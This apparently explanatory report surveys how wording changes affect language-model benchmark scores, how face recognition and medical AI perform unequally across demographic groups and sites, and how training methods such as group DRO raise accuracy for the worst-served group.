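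The damage can be much worse when the model has to write exact text, such as code. On a programming benchmark, word-level alterations to the prompt cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%. The model copied the altered words into its code, so the code failed to run even where the logic was sound.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models (which anyone can download) in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two models with nearly equal scores swapped places. For most alterations, the correlation between the old and new rankings was still above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63. A buyer can therefore trust a large lead on a benchmark more than a small one.

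### How much of the variation comes from wording?

A model may fail because a question is hard or because the wording threw it off. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues set Y to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and split its variance:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

D is the question and P is the alteration. The first term measures how much the average score differs from one question to the next, which is item difficulty. The second measures how much the score varies between wordings of the same question, averaged over all questions. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

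Suppose two models each score 80% on 100 questions, so an ordinary benchmark score would not distinguish them. The first gets the same 80 questions right in every wording, so all its variance comes from question difficulty and its brittleness is 0. The second gets every question right in 80% of wordings, so its brittleness is 1.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. The total variance shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. For a model that is right 98% of the time, it is only about 0.02, so even if wording accounted for half of it, few answers would change. Each model also answered each version only once, so the variance attributed to wording includes any randomness between runs. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

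### Accuracy in the worst of many wordings

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues at IBM, 2026) measures how often a model solves a problem in every wording tested. Its tool, BenchDrift, uses one language model to reword each problem, a second to discard rewordings that change the answer, and a third to grade the tested model's replies. The study tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems a model solves in both the original wording and every rewording, while best-case accuracy is the share it solves in at least one version.

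Microsoft's Phi-4 had a reported accuracy of 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. The gap between worst and best averaged 74.7 percentage points across all models and benchmarks.

Repetition alone could produce a low worst-case accuracy, even if a model finds no wording harder than any other. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing on any wording of any problem, independently of the others. With 20 rewordings, its worst-case accuracy, meaning the chance that it gets them all right, is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. With 50 rewordings, it would be about 8%.

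The number of rewordings therefore matters, and the paper is unclear about it. Thakur and colleagues give an average of 20.2 per problem, with a range from 3 to 92, but elsewhere they put the number at roughly 13. They say that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, had more rewordings than the two maths benchmarks, but they don't give a count for each benchmark. Phi-4 got 6.6% of the original problems wrong. If it independently had the same chance of failing on each rewording, its worst-case accuracy would be 41% with 13 rewordings and 26% with 20. Its actual worst-case accuracy was 38.2%, which is between the two.

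So Phi-4 may be just as accurate on the rewordings, on average, as on the originals. The figure does suggest that wording affects which problems the model gets wrong. Phi-4 failed 33 of the 500 problems in their original wording, but failed at least one version of 309. Thakur and colleagues turned off random sampling, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain this. A typical user asks only once, and so cares more about average accuracy over all wordings, which none of the three figures gives.

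Errors by the other models in the pipeline also accumulate. If they randomly changed the answer or marked it wrongly in 2% of rewordings, a perfect model tested with 20 rewordings would have a worst-case accuracy of about 67%. Nobody has compared these models' decisions with human judgement. When Thakur and colleagues put different models in these roles, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

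The models lost 48.9% of their previously correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, and 11.7% when white space was added. The most harmful kinds of rewording were largely the same across the tested models, which would be unlikely if their errors were random. But breaking a problem into smaller questions may not always preserve its meaning. In the paper's abridged example, the original problem includes the fact that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, but the reworded version replaces this with a question about how much thinner it is. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which was correct unless the full version gives the measurement elsewhere.

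### Do stronger models and longer reasoning remove the problem?

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on a question's wording, because they lose far more correct answers than they gain when questions are reworded. This is partly because a model that already scores 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. The stronger models also had higher worst-case scores. On GSM8K, the worst-case score was 2.8% for Mistral-7B, the weakest of the eight models on average, and 38.2% for Phi-4.

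*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models, gives better evidence that greater size doesn't solve the problem. Swapping words for synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Larger models lost more on MMLU, but less on reading comprehension and clinical questions. The MMLU result has a weakness, however. One rewritten item changes Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to a "ladder of necessities". A student who had learned the standard term could reasonably hesitate, while a tiny model that was already guessing would have little accuracy to lose.

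Other studies have also found that models score lower on paraphrased questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models on school science questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased MMLU questions, five held steady and one improved. Some of these drops may reflect memorisation. If the benchmark was in a model's training data, its original score was too high, and its score on the paraphrases is a fairer estimate of its ability. The drop is then weak evidence of how the model would handle two new wordings of a user's question.

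Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers mark the answers. They tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that rigid marking schemes often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. They conclude that modern models handle changes of template better than researchers had believed.

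*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of tone by adding one polite, irrelevant or abusive word to each question. When seven models had to answer in a single token (a word or part of one), an irrelevant word such as "banana" lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59% to 46% and GPT-5-nano's from 65% to 60%. Polite words made no reliable difference to Gemini's accuracy and lowered GPT-5-nano's by about one percentage point. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. People seldom limit a chatbot to one token, so the results from free answers better reflect ordinary use.

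The way answers were marked may also explain part of the *Brittlebench* results. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. In this comparison, they left out questions where their program could not find an answer in the reply. Claude's accuracy without reasoning fell by 2.8 points, compared with an average fall of 5.1 points for the same three alterations in the main results. Unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference, because the two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently.

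Reasoning helped only a little. It raised Claude's accuracy on the clean questions from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the loss on messy prompts from 2.8 points to 2.4. This suggests that reasoning alone does not overcome the effect of a messy prompt, although the result is for one model from 2025.

The two sides partly measure different things. Fluent paraphrases lowered Claude's score by at most 0.4 points, while garbled text lowered it by several. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable effect of paraphrasing in four models, but it measured their choices in dilemmas, such as whether to protect a watercolour or a dog from the rain, rather than the accuracy of their answers. For strong models, then, the evidence of a remaining problem comes more from messy input than from differences between clear phrasings. GPT-5 is an exception, losing 5.7 points under paraphrasing.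 It ran with minimal reasoning, and a test with its normal reasoning would show whether that setting caused the loss.

### Training for stable answers

Developers can also train a model on several phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks.

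During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answer. For 57% of the parameters in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest changes, then averages only those in the direction with the larger total for each parameter.

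Sadrieh measured how much a model's score on a question varied between phrasings, counting only questions the model could solve in at least one phrasing, because a model that was always wrong would otherwise look perfectly stable. Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved this variance in the two small models (0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters), but the larger of the two lost some accuracy.

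The advantage disappeared in two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh had trained by adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Sadrieh suspects that the method doesn't suit such weights. The larger models already varied much less. Their best versions scored below 0.03 on this measure, compared with 0.06 for the small models. Shuffling all the phrasings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably make answers more stable.

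Choosing one good template for everyone would not solve the problem either, because on average 54% of the gap between the best and worst phrasing of a question came from phrasings that suited some questions and not others. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer in every phrasing for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

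## Which groups should a system be tested on, and how unequal are the results?

People differ in how they write, and also in their faces, skin and voices, so a system can do well on average while failing many of the people it serves. Suppose testers try an invented classifier on 10,000 patients:

| Group | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 8,800 | 97.8% |
| B | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
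| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Group B makes up a tenth of the patients but suffers 300 of the 500 errors. The testers can see this only if they recorded who belonged to group B, so they have to choose the groups before they know which ones have the most errors.

### What makes a group relevant

A system should be tested on groups that the law protects from discrimination, such as those defined by sex, ethnicity, age or disability, and on any other group for which there is a known reason to expect failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of face recognition, and its *FRTE Demographics* gives two such reasons. Poor lighting under-exposes dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people photographs them at an odd angle. Height is rarely a protected attribute, but tests of a camera fixed to a passport gate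 should include it. Similarly, a speech recogniser should be tested on different accents. The relevant group may also have nothing to do with the person, as when a classifier fails on images from one hospital or one make of scanner, or a chatbot does badly in one language.

Testing should be more thorough where errors do more damage. A face recognition error rate that would be a nuisance in an app for sorting holiday photographs can harm people in a store. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retail chain whose system wrongly flagged shoppers. Staff confronted some, banned others and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted that false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

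Group size also matters, but it can be a reason to test either large or small groups. One extra error per hundred among five million users is 50,000 extra errors, far more than a small group could suffer even if the system failed every member. But an average hides poor results most easily when the group is small, and testers struggle to find enough people from small groups.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a failure completely. Suppose a system is right for 80% of young women, 100% of older women, 100% of young men and 80% of older men, with equal numbers in each group. Women and men both score 90%, and so do the young and the old. The problem appears only in intersections, which are groups defined by more than one attribute. Each added attribute multiplies the number of these groups. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24, so testers usually have to choose the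 combinations they have some reason to worry about.

A system can perform badly on a group that nobody has labelled, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. In 2020, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. It ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it 87% of the time. Many of the patients with pneumothorax already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The figure was 94% for those with a drain and 77% for those without one. A screening tool is supposed to find the untreated patients, but the dataset had no label for drains. Specialists can look for such groups by reading through a model's errors, and programs can search for clusters of similar inputs with unusually high error rates. Both methods can miss groups.

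### Measuring the difference

Worst-group accuracy, 70% in the table above, is the simplest measure, but it combines two kinds of error that can have very different consequences. The false negative rate is the share of sick people whom a model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags. Testers calculate both rates for each group and report the gaps between groups. If both rates are equal across groups, the model satisfies a condition called equalised odds.

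A model's risk scores are calibrated by group if, in every group, about 30% of the people assigned a 30% risk turn out to be sick, and likewise for other scores. If the model underestimates the risk for one group, doctors who treat everyone above a fixed score will treat too few people in that group.

An imperfect model can't do well on all these measures when base rates differ, meaning the condition is more common in one group than another. Consider the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity from the discussion of label shift, and suppose that 20% of one group and 2% of another are sick. The error rates are identical, but a flagged person has a 69% chance of being sick in the first group and a 16% chance in the second. If the model gives those two figures as its risk estimates, it is calibrated. But a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 50% will treat 90% of the sick people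 in the first group and none in the second. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that this kind of conflict always arises unless base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. Testers can report every measure, but somebody has to decide which ones should be equal across groups.

### Skin and faces

An imaging program can perform worse on dark skin at a step that comes before diagnosis. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Benčević and colleagues, who used several collections of photographs to test a network that outlines skin lesions. The network scored 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means that its outline matches the reference outline perfectly. The score is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If the outlines are the same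 size, 0.744 means that about a quarter of each lies outside the other. A poor outline needn't lead to a wrong diagnosis, so the scores don't measure missed cancers. Fahad and colleagues count only three of the review's 24 imaging studies as addressing fairness, so similar gaps could easily exist elsewhere unmeasured.

Researchers have tested face recognition much more thoroughly. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. But the study prompted NIST to measure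 demographic differences in recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

NIST's first results, published in *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), covered nearly 200 face recognition algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. A false negative is a failure to link two photographs of the same person, and a false positive is a link between photographs of two different people. False positive rates varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. False negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photograph, but false positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from one of the groups.

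The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that searches for faces in a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs. With one algorithm, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the algorithms more chances to produce a false match for them, but this explains only a small part of the 200-fold difference. NIST warns that the figures won't carry over to galleries with a different mix of people. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persist in NIST's latest results for one-to-one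 matching, such as checking a traveller against a passport.

The gap also depends on the settings the user chooses. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports tests of the software police use to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photographs in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. The custody images contained equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. The software scores each comparison for similarity and returns only those above a threshold.

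| Threshold | False positives, Black people | False positives, White people | Correct matches found, Black people | Correct matches found, White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

The false positive columns show the share of searches that returned at least one candidate when the person was not in the database. At the strictest setting, the inequality shifted from false positives to missed matches. The software wrongly matched nobody, but it missed 13% of the Black volunteers' photographs and 9% of the White volunteers'.

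The table also shows why a single number for inequality can mislead. At a threshold of 0.70, the false positive rate for Black people was about 4 times the rate for White people, and at 0.80 it was about 140 times. The stricter setting looks far more unequal by this ratio, but the difference between the rates fell from 39 percentage points to 5. The ratio at 0.80 is also unstable, because the rate for White people was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large. It's more useful to see both groups' rates.

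At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a test by ethnicity alone would have greatly understated the problem for Black women and overstated it for Black men. The laboratory did not report results for combinations of sex, ethnicity and age. With 401 volunteers, it would have had about 17 people in each combination.

Who ends up on a list of suspects can depend more on whom police search for than on the algorithm's own bias. If police searched for equal numbers of people from each combination of sex and ethnicity, with a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the wrongly matched people at the top of the lists, and White men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%.

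The police software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had significantly reduced bias. The UK government has chosen a different company's algorithm for a new national service. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) states that this algorithm has accurate settings at which performance doesn't vary significantly between groups.

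Finding no significant difference between groups is weaker than showing that their results are equal. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers another product, which scans passers-by in the street for people on a watchlist. The laboratory judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, where the false alert rate was about 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, but not at 50. At 55, however, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, even with a watchlist ten times as long, so the test had little power to detect a difference between groups. The result is still good for passers-by, because such rare errors harm few people however they are distributed.

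### Patients' own words

Groups may also differ in how they describe the same illness. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell 1,000 cases from US medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial and work strain, and one that framed the illness in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. The 12 open-weight models tested chose the correct answer 63.5% of the time for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the second and 53.1% for the third. Larger models were more accurate but showed no sign of a smaller gap.

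In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." In the clinical version, the patient has no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but with the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, apparently mistaking the denial for a symptom.

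Part of the gap may have other causes. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and usually contained extra medical details, and the model that wrote them was set to produce more varied text. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age explicitly and added at most one relevant detail. The gap on these questions was 6.5 points, about two thirds of its full size, with a wide margin of error. Three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300 retellings but rated the patients' versions as less realistic. The study is good evidence that these models are sensitive to how someone tells a story, but it doesn't measure how much worse they serve any real community, whose members may not talk the way these versions are written.

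In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of patients, swapped or removed the patient's gender, and made some descriptions more emotional or more uncertain. Ten physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the one most of three physicians had given for the original description.

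On the original versions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians averaged 90.5%. With emotional language, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. These two models and Meta's Llama 3.3 lost more when the tone changed than when the gender did. Google's MedGemma never lost more than 3.6 points, but it had the lowest accuracy on the original versions. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

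Because a rewrite might change what a sensible doctor would do, Gourabathina and colleagues also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In those cases, the physicians' accuracy changed by less than a point, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen lost 13.0. The models' losses are more informative than the physicians' stability, which the selection almost guaranteed, because the models changed their answers where the majority of physicians saw no reason to. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), models were also more sensitive to gender and style than human readers were, but those readers were medical students.

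Stating a user's identity outright may affect accuracy less than how the message is worded. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or unemployed. Its accuracy on factual questions varied by up to 3.8 points across 18 identities. The questions weren't medical, so the comparison is rough. None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better.

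### Fairness that stays behind at the first hospital

All the gaps so far come from one set of test conditions. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a gap closed under one set of conditions stays closed under others. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The networks covered four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, and recognising an X-ray with nothing wrong. For each task, the researchers considered age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. They used six training methods, some designed to remove demographic shortcuts, with 12 settings for each method and three random starts per setting.

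They measured the error most likely to delay treatment, which is missing a disease or calling a sick patient healthy. With ordinary training, the rate of this error differed by up to 30 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. The networks' internal features also contained a lot of information about patients' age, race and sex, and networks with more of it tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the task of recognising a clear X-ray. This is consistent with the networks using demographics as a shortcut, although a correlation can't prove it.

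The special training methods worked on new X-rays from the same hospital. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other, and some of the methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance. But when the task was to recognise a clear X-ray, networks with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, as expected from the conflict between the measures.

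Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed better overall in Boston also performed better overall elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a much less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have been a very good way to get a fair one elsewhere. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for gaps between groups defined by both race and sex was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive one.

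A simple sum explains how a fair model can become unfair:

gap at the new site = gap at the old site + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

Yang and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from California and then tested it in Boston. In California, the rates at which it misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy differed by 0.1 points. In Boston, the same network made this error more often, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

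The smallest gap at the original site is therefore a poor guide to choosing a model. Among networks with good overall performance, choosing the one whose internal features revealed least about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average over 42 combinations of site, task and attribute. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the certainty of this advantage. Comparing two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value that small, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 random resamplings as separate evidence. The transfer test also covers only chest X-rays, and only one of the five new collections recorded race.

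In *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) cite a test of a skin-disease model at a teledermatology clinic in Colombia, where gaps between groups were much larger than the fairly small ones in the original data. They suggest that fairness is a property of a model and its environment together, which seems right given the sum above.

Developers should therefore test each group under each condition. The lesion classifier needed a separate result for each of its 30 combinations of skin tone and camera, and any claim about groups that is meant to hold in more than one place needs the same breakdown. Checking the groups with all sites pooled, and then the sites with all groups pooled, could miss a failure in one group at one site, just as checking sex and age separately did. Conditions can matter as much as demographics. In the street test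 of live face recognition, the share of watchlist members that the software recognised ranged from 86% for White men to 94% for Black men, and from 84% to 93% between filming locations and dates. Only the difference between locations and dates was statistically significant. A hospital that buys a classifier needs to measure the gaps among its own patients, even if the developer's results were excellent.

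### Equality, a minimum, or the best for each group?

When a system performs better for some groups than for others in testing, people disagree about what the developer should aim for. Some want equal performance for every group. Others want every group to reach an acceptable minimum. Still others want the system to work as well as it can for each group, regardless of how well it works for the others.

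The main objection to equality as a goal is that one can achieve it by making the better-served group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it happens in practice. Singh and colleagues tried several ways of narrowing the gap between voices, with these results averaged over 11 models:

| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
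| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Follow an instruction to ignore how the patient talks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Extract the facts into a form, then apply extra reasoning and tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |
| Rewrite the account as a clinical note, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The form with tools had the smallest gap, but it was the least accurate method in the table for everyone. The instruction to ignore the patient's manner also narrowed the gap, but it did so by making answers to the clinical voice worse, without really helping anyone else. Rewriting narrowed the gap mostly by improving the answers to patients.

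The harder choice is between rewriting and step-by-step reasoning. Both are right for 58.6% of the patients' accounts, so a minimum standard favors neither. Someone who wants the best for each group would choose step-by-step reasoning, because it raises accuracy by 4.3 points for the clinical voice without lowering it for the patients. A supporter of equality would choose rewriting, but would have to explain why the smaller gap matters to patients who get the same accuracy either way.

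In some settings, a gap in accuracy between groups can itself cause harm. When people compete for loans or jobs, more accurate decisions for one group can put the other at a disadvantage. Police software that makes a disproportionate share of its false matches among Black women exposes them to disproportionate suspicion. In medicine, a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't usually take anything from another, but a gap is still a useful warning that a model may be relying on a shortcut, whether or not equality matters for its own sake.

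A minimum standard is the most natural fit for a robustness claim, and it rules out levelling down below the minimum. However, somebody has to choose the minimum, and the standard gives developers who have met it no reason to improve results further for the worst-served group. Aiming for the best attainable result avoids both problems, but nobody knows what is attainable. The network that outlined lesions poorly on dark skin might be close to the limit for such photographs, or its developers might have had too few of them. It is hard to check whether difficulty explains a poor result until someone has collected more data and tried training on it.

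Systems also can't always treat groups separately. NIST notes that a face recognition system normally uses one threshold for everyone, because it can't adjust to the person in the photograph. In medicine, Yang and colleagues point out that sex causes some differences in disease, as with breast cancer, so a model that ignored it completely could serve patients worse. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues likewise prefer choosing fairness measures to suit the clinical context over requiring statistical equality everywhere.

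Whether a change levels down can depend on whose interests one counts. In the police software test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group but reduced the share of correct matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%. The higher threshold is better for innocent people in the database and worse for victims whose attackers go unidentified. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces objected to a similar trade-off. After complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, the forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased.

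## Can training raise performance for the worst-served group?

Training can greatly improve performance for the worst-served group when developers know which examples the model fails on and why, but the gains are much less reliable when they don't.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. A group that supplies 2% of the examples therefore carries 2% of the weight. Suppose a training set has 980 examples from group A and 20 from group B, and training could produce either of two models:

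| | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Average over all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.138 |
| Model 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.153 |

Ordinary training favours model 1, although it is far worse than model 2 for group B. Cutting group A's loss by 0.01 lowers the overall average loss as much as cutting group B's by 0.49. If the two groups had equal weight, the average loss would be 1.05 for model 1 and 0.225 for model 2, and training would favour model 2.

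A model can perform poorly on a small group when it learns a shortcut that works for the majority but fails for that group. If the same rule works for everyone, the group's small size does no harm, because the model can learn the rule from the majority.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the 4,795 training images show a bird in its usual surroundings, and only 56, about 1%, show a waterbird on land.

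A network trained in the ordinary way classified all the training images correctly, including those 56. On new images, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in its worst group. It had probably memorised the exceptions and still relied on the background for birds it hadn't seen.

### Giving small groups more weight

The simplest remedy is resampling, in which the training program draws examples from every group equally often. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 images in the smallest group is then drawn about 21 times as often as before. Reweighting has much the same effect, but it multiplies each example's loss by a weight instead of changing how often the example is drawn. A developer could also discard images until every group has 56, but that would leave 224 images, less than 5% of the set.

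Equal weights may not be the right weights, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Let L(g) be the average loss in group g. Group DRO looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

minimum over θ of [maximum over g of L(g)]

It does so in repeated steps:

1. Give each group a starting weight q(g), with the weights adding up to 1.
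2. Measure each group's current loss.
3. Multiply each q(g) by exp(η × L(g)), where η is a step size, then divide by the total so that the weights again add up to 1.
4. Change the parameters slightly to reduce the sum of q(g) × L(g), and return to step 2.

If groups A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, η is 1 and the losses are those of model 1, B's weight rises to 0.87 in one step. Real training runs use smaller steps.

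Sagawa and colleagues show that fixed weights cannot always replace this procedure. When the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, suitable weights exist, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so suitable weights may not exist. In a toy example with two data points, the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a solution that suits one point and has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

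Group DRO also fails if the network can memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on recognising blond hair in the celebrity portraits described earlier, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, the method has almost no difference between groups to act on.

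The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by heavily penalising large parameters. On Waterbirds, the penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit everything does best on average by getting the rare images wrong. With the same kind of penalty, group DRO reached 84.6%.

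The table shows worst-group accuracy after further tuning, with average accuracy in brackets. The third task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in this task is to rely on words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions.

| | Ordinary training | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
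| Celebrity portraits | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group on all three tasks, but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Resampling achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks, but was slightly worse than doing nothing on sentence pairs.

### Retraining only the last layer

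In 2023, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. A developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except its last layer, and refits that layer on data in which every group counts equally. This works if the earlier layers already detect the shape of the bird but the last layer gives too much weight to the background.

Training seems to raise performance for the worst-served group on Waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) that last-layer retraining reached 90.2% accuracy in the worst group and 97.0% on average, only 0.3 points below the average for ordinary training. On the celebrity portraits, the method reached 80.7% in the worst group, well below the 89.3% for group DRO.

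### When nobody has labelled the groups

All these methods require a label showing which group each example belongs to. Just Train Twice instead estimates the groups from the model's mistakes. It trains a model briefly, gives extra weight to the examples that model gets wrong, and trains again. A model that relies on the background will mostly misclassify birds in unusual places, so its errors roughly identify the rare groups. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to 83.8%.

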